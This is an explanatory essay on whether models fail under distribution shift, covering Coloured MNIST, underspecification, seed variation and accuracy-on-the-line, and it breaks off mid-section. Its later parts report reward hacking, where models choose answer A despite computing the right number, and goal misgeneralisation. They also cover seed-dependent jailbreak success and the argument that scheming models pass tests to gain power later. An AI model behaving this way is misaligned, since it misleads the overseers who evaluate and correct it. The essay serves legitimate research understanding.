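# Telling whether a model will fail outside its training distribution, or certifying that it will not

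## What it means for a model to be sound outside its training data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that a person wrote. During training, an algorithm compares the model's answers with the right ones and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors. The trained model can be very accurate on data like its training examples and still fail badly when conditions change, while another model with the same test score may keep working. A hospital buying a tumour detector, or a company about to release a chatbot, would like to know beforehand which kind of model it has.

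Developers usually check a model with a held-out test, in which they split their data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. Developers may do anything they like with the training set, and the models are ranked by their results on the test set. The test catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it assumes that the cases the model meets in use come from the same probability distribution as the training data. This means that the same kinds of case appear, as often as in training, with the same right answers. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A change in distribution between training and use is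 a distribution shift.

Developers often arrange their data so that the same-distribution assumption holds. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the curators shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Data in nature is not shuffled this way. In the dialogue that closes the paper, a graduate student remembers a professor calling the assumption "the big lie in machine learning".

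Some distribution shifts reduce a model's performance much more than others. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with real-world shifts in *WILDS*. On one, a tumour detector scored 93.2% on new tissue slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 70.3% on slides from a different hospital. They chose the ten datasets because the shifts reduced performance, and they also describe real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, so these figures are evidence that large losses happen but not of how common they are.

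### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others less, while the right answer to each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The model should still label a pedestrian in the dark as a pedestrian.

In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity. They become less accurate as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Demand may now be different on an equally warm afternoon.

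A subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups that were all present in training. Koh and colleagues tested a model that classifies land use from satellite images of every world region. Its accuracy was 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, so a customer who uses it only on African images would get much lower accuracy than the overall score suggests.

Real shifts tend to mix these kinds, and the names are not fully settled. Tamang and colleagues count a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier as concept shift, although the change there is the appearance of a new class. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift breaks down when the training data and the new data do not cover the same inputs. That seems right, because an input that never occurred in training has no earlier answer that could have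 changed. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) says the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking that the part supposed to stay stable does. For example, calling a shift "covariate shift" does not help if the right answers have changed too.

### Two models and one test

Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The classifier can do well on these pictures by using the background, but then fail on a cow on a beach. The background is a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the answer in training but not under some shift. In systems that act, the shortcut can be a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Competently pursuing such a goal under a shift is called goal misgeneralisation.

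Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST to study shortcuts in a controlled setting. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. A model that uses only shape can therefore predict the final label correctly at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green to match the final label, with some exceptions. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, or 85% on average. In the test environment it matched only 10% of the time.

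*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces this task to two bits of input, one for shape and one for colour. Two very simple models then cover the interesting cases. Model A answers by shape alone, and Model B by colour alone. The real networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained come close to them:

| Predictor | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy under the shift |
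|---|---|---|
| Model A (shape only) | 75% | 75% |
| Model B (colour only) | 85% | 10% |
| Network trained on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Network trained on coloured images | 87.4% | 17.1% |

An ordinary held-out test prefers Model B by ten points. It would be wrong to blame this on a sloppy test or too little data. When shape and colour disagree about an image from the training distribution, colour is right about 65% of the time, so even a rule that used both features could do no better than to follow colour always. Model B is the best possible predictor for the distribution it came from. (The coloured-image network's 87.4% is above that ceiling, presumably because it also memorised some of the randomly flipped labels.)

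Under the shift, colour predicts the right label for only about 4% of the images where colour and shape disagree. This is a concept shift, because the right answer to a given coloured image has changed. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) makes the same observation about its own variants of the task. The relation between shape and label has not changed, so the shift does not affect Model A, which ignores colour.

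The preference for Model B can persist even when the training method is designed to remove it. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, a training method that penalises features whose relation to the label differs between environments, and their network reached 66.9% under the shift. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) ran the same method on the same kind of data in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence*, and it scored 10.0%, no better than ordinary training. They chose among the trained versions by the standard measure, accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, and they argue that this favours whichever model exploits the training distribution best. Other details of the two experiments also differ, so the choice of version may not explain the whole gap.

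### Sound for which shifts, and up to what limit

Calling Model A "good out of distribution" has no definite meaning until we specify which distributions we mean, because almost every distribution differs from the training distribution. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that a two-way split is too coarse, using the example of a network trained to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design, seen from angles included in the training set, is barely outside the training data. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below is far outside it. If the network trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls in a gap in the middle of the data. The post places a chatbot put in charge of running the world in the same region as the wooden fork.

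A definite claim has to name two things. One is the shift set *S*, the set of distributions for which the claim should hold. The other is a limit *ε* on the failure rate. A model *f* is sound, relative to both, if

failure rate of *f* on *Q* < *ε*, for every distribution *Q* in *S*.

"Failure" can mean a wrong label, or anything else that an evaluator is able to define and count. The two models show how much hangs on the choice. Suppose that only the match between colour and label can vary:

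| Share of images whose colour matches the label | Limit of 30% failures | Limit of 22% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 80% to 90% | Both models are sound | Only Model B is sound |
| Anywhere from 10% to 90% | Only Model A is sound | Neither model is sound |

So Model B is the better choice if colour is certain to keep matching the label at least 80% of the time, because a model that ignores colour then gives up accuracy without any benefit.

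No model can be sound under every shift, so the choice of a shift set is unavoidable. Zhao gives the argument for inputs that never occur in training but do occur in use. Two worlds can agree on everything in the training data and assign opposite answers to the new inputs. Training goes identically in both, so it yields the same model, which must be wrong on the new inputs in at least one of the worlds. Koh and colleagues assume this when they say that models cannot be expected to generalise to arbitrary shifts. Arjovsky and colleagues define their target as the worst case over all possible experimental conditions, including hypothetical ones such as switching off the Sun, but they can do so only because they also assume that part of the data-generating process stays fixed. At the other extreme, if the shift set contains only the training distribution, soundness reduces to the ordinary held-out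 test.

Engineers of driverless cars already write down something like a shift set, called the operational design domain, which lists the places, weather, roads and traffic in which the car is supposed to work. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that this description is "part of the claim itself" and not a qualification an evaluator may add afterwards. Conclusions about driving outside the domain need separate evidence.

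Specifying the shift set is much harder for a chatbot, because what a user types next depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that an evaluator can always specify a mathematical distribution over conversations, but that this is no evidence that future conversations will follow it. Any shift set for a general-purpose model therefore involves a good deal of judgement, which is a reason to state it openly so that readers can dispute it.

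### Average case and worst case

Under the definition above, a single bad distribution in *S* makes the model unsound. Many published scores are averages, which can differ greatly from the worst case. In WILDS, a classifier of toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average but 56.0% of the time on the demographic group where it did worst.

For subpopulation shifts, the failure rate on any mixture of groups is the weighted average of the failure rates on the individual groups, so it can never exceed the rate on the worst group. An evaluator who has measured every group therefore has a bound on the failure rate for any change in their proportions, provided that behaviour within each group stays the same and no group is left out.

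Average accuracy can also rank models in the wrong order for a cautious buyer. Suppose that nine deployments in ten resemble the training data and the tenth has the reversed colours. Model B then averages 77.5% and Model A 75%, although B is wrong nine times out of ten in the tenth deployment. Salaudeen and Koyejo saw something similar with real networks. On Coloured MNIST, one method beat ordinary training by 55.6% to 51.5% on average across the three environments, but the two were nearly equal in the worst environment, at 10.2% and 10.0%. Salaudeen and Koyejo's own method was much steadier, with 53.0% in its worst environment. However, a coin toss would get 50% in every environment, so steadiness is of little use unless the limit is also strict enough.

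Whether to judge a model by its average or its worst-case performance depends on how much harm a failure does and who suffers it. If errors do little harm and are spread evenly, the average is probably the right measure. It is a poor guide when one hospital or one group of users would suffer all of the harm.

### A question about a model and a question about an input

Whether a model will fail under given conditions is a question about the model and a set of distributions. OOD detectors flag single inputs or conversations that are unlike the training data, and people easily mistake their results for an answer to that question.

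A model can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. Every combination of shape and colour in the shifted Coloured MNIST data was already common in training. Only the proportions and the right answers have changed, so no single image looks odd, yet Model B fails on 90% of the images. A blue digit would be new to both models, but Model A would still classify it correctly. Whether the model is uncertain is a third question, and in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) insist on separating it from whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier that has seen only cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with full confidence if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

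### What a verdict can claim

An evaluator can report several kinds of result about a model, and they differ in what would prove them wrong.

- An accuracy estimate predicts the model's accuracy on new data, without a guarantee. "Model B will score about 10% on these images" is an estimate for one distribution, and leaves the rest of the shift set open.
- A certificate is a proved bound on the failure rate that holds under stated assumptions. Model A has one: if a shift changes only the colours, and shape goes on matching the label 75% of the time, then its failure rate is 25% whatever the colours do. A change in people's handwriting would void the assumption and leave the proof intact but useless.
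- A fault found is a distribution in the shift set on which the failure rate reaches the limit. One such distribution is enough to show that the model is unsound. One wrong answer is not, because the limit concerns a rate: Model A gets a quarter of all images wrong and is still sound at a limit of 30%.
- No fault found is a report on a search. It claims that certain tests, with a certain amount of effort, turned up nothing. Model B passes a search of this kind if the evaluator tries only the two training environments and allows 30% failures. A clean result counts in favour of soundness only to the extent that the search would probably have exposed a fault if there had been one.

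## Why the same test score can hide different behaviour

Model B scores higher on the held-out Coloured MNIST test because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data. If colour instead matched the label 75% of the time in training, as often as shape does, Models A and B would both score 75%. They would disagree on 37.5% of the images, with each right on half of those, and no other rule using the two features could do better overall. Under the shift described earlier, Model B would still fall to 10%, and a developer who happened to have it would have had no warning from the test.

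*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the original example and the changed one as separate problems. The paper uses the term "structural failure" for cases where the best predictor for the training distribution has to use a shortcut. It calls a training procedure "underspecified" when the procedure could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance.

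### The argument from underdetermination

Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the same evidence fits several incompatible theories. For trained models the argument runs as follows:

1. Among the functions that training could return, many fit the training data and pass the held-out test.
2. Some of these functions behave differently on other distributions in the shift set, and at least one of them reaches the failure limit there.
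3. The held-out test measures performance on the training distribution only, where all these functions score about the same.

It follows that a good held-out score does not show whether the model is sound.

Premise 1 is hard to doubt for neural networks, because they often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, so many settings fit the data. It can also hold for very small models, such as the textbook epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues use as an example. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate *β* and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so the early case numbers determine only this difference. A disease with *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 10 and another with *β* = 1.3 and *D* = 1 both grow at a rate of 0.3 a day and fit the early data equally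 well. But in the model, about 40% of the population is infected at the peak of the ten-day disease, compared with about 3% for the one-day disease. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of *D* at which the fitting program happened to start.

Premise 2 depends on the shift set and becomes easier to satisfy as the set grows. Premise 3 is close to a definition. A larger held-out test would only measure the same 75% more precisely.

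The conclusion leaves open whether the model is sound. If training always returned the sound function, the argument would still be correct but would pose no practical problem. So we need to know which functions training returns in practice.

### Same training, different random seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of Google's language model BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. All the copies started with the same BERT weights. They differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples, both of which depend on the seed, the starting value of a random number generator. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs.

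They then tested the copies on HANS, a test set that exposes models relying on shared words instead of grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%. The seed determined how badly each copy did, but most had learned the word-overlap shortcut to some degree, and even the best of the 100 was not good.

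On other constructions the copies agreed and were all wrong. When the trap involved a passive sentence, no copy scored above 4%. So although differences between seeds show that the test score did not fully determine how the model behaves, agreement between seeds does not show that the model generalises correctly.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the error, plotted over all possible weights, has many equally low valleys, and that small accidents decide which one a training run ends in. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later finding that the copies with relatively good results on the word-overlap sentences lie in a different valley from the copies that failed.

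D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to images, medicine and other language tasks, with mixed results. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread grew more than twentyfold, but the seed still mattered much less than the pixelation, which lowered average accuracy by 56 points.

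The random seed mattered more for a classifier of eye disease. Two copies that differed only in their seed gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed on images from a fifth. The seed also mattered a good deal for BERT models that score how similar two sentences are. Their held-out performance was nearly constant, but some relied on gender stereotypes about professions far more than others. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

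*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a cleaner split among small language models trained with 80 random seeds to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can swim has barked" into a question, English moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, giving "Has the dog that can swim barked?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, giving "Can the dog that swim has barked?" The training questions fitted both rules. On test sentences where the rules differ, a model that follows the grammatical rule scores 100% and one that follows the crude rule scores 0%. With some mixtures of training data, the runs clustered at these two extremes. With one mixture, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, while three-layer models clustered around 70%. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports the same variation between runs on this task when the training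 data supports competing rules.

The effect persists in larger and more recent language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 models of a billion parameters each. They found that which prompts got past a model's refusals depended much more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data, although how often jailbreaks succeeded overall depended more on the data. A developer who retrains a model from scratch on the same data should therefore not assume that old safety results about particular prompts still apply.

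Differences between models trained with different random seeds may shrink as models get larger, which would weaken the argument. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared such models' predictions for each next word or word fragment. Late in training, the predictions of larger models moved closer together again, whereas those of smaller models never did. However, the convergence was weaker for rare words, and failures under a shift may well involve rare inputs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs and found only two outliers in accuracy on standard tasks, which is consistent with the argument because it starts from models with similar scores.

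### When the model learns the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains an agent by rewarding it for the results of its actions. The trained agent can appear to pursue a goal, and underdetermination applies to that goal too. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every level, including held-out levels of the same kind. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

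Further tests are needed to find out which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which it could pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned something different. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

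Their definition of goal misgeneralisation has two parts. The agent earns little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour still looks directed at some goal. To make the second part precise, they compare two explanations of a recorded path *τ*. Let *p*_agt(*τ*) be the probability of the path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over many reward functions, and let *p*_dev(*τ*) be its probability if it came from a policy with no goal. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if, on average over the agent's paths,

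*p*_agt(*τ*) > *p*_dev(*τ*).

In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that got stuck. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. The model must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. It need not represent a goal internally. In one example, the researchers showed Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values and then evaluate an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" All ten dialogues fitted the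 rule "ask at least one question before answering".

Another of their examples shows why a capable agent with a wrong goal is a different problem from an agent that makes errors. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing, which typically does little harm. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly, collected repeated penalties and scored far below an agent that moved at random. It kept following the bot even though it could observe the penalties.

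Improving the agent also has different effects in the two cases. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions reduce clumsy errors, but if the system's estimate of what is valuable is biased, they help it reach the wrong outcome more efficiently. Pursuit of the wrong outcome is also harder to detect, because an evaluator who checks whether the CoinRun agent can jump over pits and avoid enemies will find no fault.

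*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a version of CoinRun for language models. The researchers turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. In one condition the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could get the same reward by solving the problem or by just choosing A. When tested on questions with shuffled options, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained in this condition chose A 99% of the time and was right 26% of the time, whereas the same model trained on shuffled options was right about 67% of the time.

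Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model often worked out the right number in its written reasoning and then chose A anyway, so the failures were not simply a loss of arithmetic ability. The share of such cases was 66% when judged by a language model, but 19% under a stricter check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning. The effect is clearly there, but its size is uncertain. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters mostly avoided the shortcut, although an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not. Some models also kept the habit after further training had apparently removed it. After 200 more training steps on shuffled options, two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects, though that test had only 50 questions.

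### From "many bad functions fit" to "training finds one"

These experiments show that training can produce a bad function that fits the training data, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralisation, and Langosco and colleagues fixed the coin's position on purpose. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that training in an environment where two goals are indistinguishable may result in goal misgeneralisation, but indistinguishability alone cannot establish that it will, or even that it is likely to.

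Counting arguments are meant to show that training has probably produced an unwanted function, because far more unwanted functions than wanted ones fit the training data. A well-known version concerns schemers, which are models that behave well in training in order to gain power later, and which might recognise tests and pass them for the same reason. *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that many different goals would lead a capable model to scheme, and that a model with any of these goals would do nearly as well as possible in training.

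Critics reply that such counts don't show which functions training finds, because the same reasoning leads to a false prediction. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 new images into two classes. There are 2^100 ways to label them, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit the training data while producing any of these labellings. Fewer than one in three million of them gets 75 or more images right. If training were equally likely to produce any function that fits the training data, practically every such network would score near 50% on a held-out test. Real networks do much better. The one trained on grey digits in the previous section came within two points of the best possible score. Training is evidently far more likely to produce some functions than others, and a bare count leaves this out.

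I think the critics are right about bare counts, but their example does not settle the matter.

 What matters is how much probability training gives to each function. Write *w*(*f*) for the probability that training returns the function *f*. Then

probability that a model which passes the test is unsound = (sum of *w*(*f*) over unsound functions that pass) ÷ (sum of *w*(*f*) over all functions that pass).

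A bare count wrongly treats every *w*(*f*) as equal. Networks succeed on held-out data because training gives little weight to functions that fail the held-out test, but the formula already leaves those functions out. We can't infer from that success how the remaining weight divides between "go to the coin" and "go to the right", which are both simple rules.

*Scheming AIs* does not set probabilities in proportion to the number of goals either, and it calls its own argument "hazy". It asks sceptics what grounds there are for assuming that training produced something else, if many goals lead to scheming and all of them do well in training. That question is a good reason to look for evidence before trusting a powerful model, but it does not make scheming likely.

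Experiments can measure how often models learn each of the rules that fit their training data, and the results vary a lot. When the coin was always at the end during training, Langosco and colleagues' agents learned the wrong goal consistently across seeds. On the question-forming task, most six-layer models trained on one data mixture learned the right rule. "Choose A" fitted Mishra and colleagues' training data perfectly, yet the small Qwen models adopted it and the large ones mostly did not. The number of rules that fit the data cannot explain such differences. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour stand-in goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback, which is plausible but still far from a way to predict what a model will learn.

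### Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

Some alignment researchers argue that a model's capabilities will survive a distribution shift more reliably than its alignment, the extent to which it pursues what its developers intend. Their main reason is that mistakes of competence have results that help the agent correct them. An agent that writes faulty code gets an error message and can fix the code, but one that has learned to please customers instead of informing them gets pleased customers and no sign of a mistake. A second reason is that almost any demanding task rewards general competence, even if the developers set it up badly, whereas only carefully designed feedback rewards the intended goal.

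*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) offers some support for this. When experimenters rewrote inputs without changing their meaning, language models that could still handle the new form often stayed about as useful, while their alignment failures rose more sharply. But the cause may simply be that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the rest of training, which would by itself make safe behaviour generalise less well.

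One objection to this argument is that capabilities often fail to generalise too. The ResNet-50 classifiers lost most of their accuracy on pixelated images, and they had no feedback to help them correct their mistakes. The argument is much stronger for agents that can check their own work than for classifiers that answer once.

Another objection is that language models, unlike the CoinRun agent, have learned a good deal about human intentions from human writing, so further training may easily pick out the intended goal. But the models that calculated the right answer and then chose A show that a model can have relevant knowledge without acting on it. Defenders of alignment's prospects also suggest that a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend would correct its own remaining faults. That may be true, but training would first have to produce that goal, using feedback that also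 fits other goals.

The objection with the best experimental support is that more varied training can teach a model the intended goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. But Langosco and colleagues knew to vary the coin's position. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the Covid-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user who liked meeting friends there. For more varied training to help, its developers would have had to think of including a pandemic in the training data.

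## Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

A held-out score might be good evidence that a model is sound, even though it cannot prove it. If models with higher in-distribution accuracy nearly always did better on new data too, a developer could choose the model with the highest score and expect it to perform best under a shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found this pattern for many kinds of model and many shifts.

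The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, and varied the settings, the amount of data and the length of training. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one. They then plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical.

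Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so the distance from 98% to 99% is about eleven times the distance from 50% to 51%. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a straight trend on ordinary axes has to stop or bend, but on probit axes it can continue. The points also lay closer to a straight line on probit axes than on ordinary ones.

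Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 closely predicted accuracy on a later collection built in much the same way. A straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (an R² of 0.997). For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. Most models lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount, and training longer or on more data only moved a model along the line.

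### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory. Suppose each input is a point in *d*-dimensional space and the two classes form round clouds of spread *σ*, centred at *μ* and −*μ*. A linear classifier whose weights form a vector *θ* of length 1 has accuracy Φ(*θ*·*μ*/*σ*). Now let a shift multiply the centre by *α*, push it a distance *β* in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by *γ*. Then

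Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (*α*/*γ*) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (*β*/*γσ*) × *θ*·Δ.

Without the last term, this is a straight line on probit axes. With *α* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1, a model with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9% and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The last term scatters models around the line, but the scatter is small, of order 1/√*d*, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given *θ*.

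The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to what the models learned. A shift that reverses a shortcut breaks that condition because the models learned to use the shortcut in training, and those that rely on it most lose the most accuracy. According to the paper, the relationship can also stop being linear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction of the shift.

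Results from 2021 already showed that the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data fails on some datasets. On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tumour slides, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The linear fit was also poor when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93, which agrees with the theory.

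### A line that slopes downward

Models A and B show how the trend can reverse. Consider a family of models between them, each of which answers by colour on a random share *c* of the images and by shape on the rest. If colour matches the label on *m* per cent of the test images, a member of the family scores

accuracy = 75 + *c* × (*m* − 75) per cent.

| Share of images answered by colour | Training distribution (*m* = 85) | Mild shift (*m* = 80) | Reversed colours (*m* = 10) |
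|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Model A) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 (Model B) | 85% | 80% | 10% |

For each point of accuracy gained on the training distribution, accuracy on the new data rises by half a point under the mild shift and falls by six and a half points under the reversed colours. The trend changes direction at *m* = 75, where colour stops being a better guide than shape.

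Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the same pattern in real data, the Camelyon17 slides. They took ten networks trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of last layers with a penalty that made the members of each set rely on different features. Within nearly every network, some versions gained in-distribution accuracy while losing accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern was clearest in the sets trained with the penalty, where accuracy at the new hospital often rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell.

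Teney and colleagues also explain how a large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues could have missed the effect: when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the points spread out vertically and the downward trends disappeared. They found inverse trends of varying strength on four of five other datasets, so the effect is not limited to tumour slides, but we can't tell from this how common it is.

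Errors in the training labels can also help reverse the trend. Without the flipped labels in Coloured MNIST, shape would predict the label perfectly, and the most accurate model would ignore colour. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show more generally in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make in-distribution and OOD accuracy negatively correlated.

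### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Many benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing models) showed upward trends, even though downward ones are possible. This may be because shortcuts do little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that most of these benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would make a shortcut harmful.

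They call such a benchmark misspecified. In the table's mild shift, for example, the data is out-of-distribution but colour is still the better predictor, so Model B scores higher by relying on it. In a well-specified benchmark, relying on the shortcut must lower accuracy under the shift. For our two models, this means Model A must beat Model B on the new data, which happens when *m* < 75. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal whether models rely on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. In their audit of leading datasets, most still showed the line and only a few were well-specified.

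Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays by looking for chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes after diagnosing the condition, and many of the images showed one. Such a model could miss patients who have not yet been treated. A test at a second hospital would not reveal this problem if most of its images of collapsed lungs also came from treated patients.

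The design of the benchmarks may be part of the explanation. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which the new data looks different, from correlation shift, in which a feature's relation to the label changes. It classifies PACS, a benchmark that moves between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, as diversity shift and Coloured MNIST as correlation shift. A sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but the change in style doesn't necessarily make the model's shortcuts misleading. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relations between features and labels in real data.

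By this argument, a benchmark with a clean upward line is a poor test for shortcuts. The line can still help in choosing a model. If a company's future customers differ from its training data only in the way that the benchmark's test data does, choosing the most accurate model is the right policy. A benchmark without a clean line is not necessarily well-specified, because added noise can disrupt the line without involving a shortcut.

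### Failures hidden inside an average

Even when models that do better on familiar data consistently do better on a new benchmark overall, they may do worse on some groups of examples within it. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) found individual images that better models were more likely to get wrong. They collected 1,000 such images in a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. As models improved by 20% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, their accuracy on this set fell by nearly 20%.

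Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for much larger groups with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 varied models on the same task and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Choose a subset size *S*, and look for the *S* examples on which the models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their in-distribution accuracy.

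There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce

correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + *λ* × (*S* − sum of weights)².

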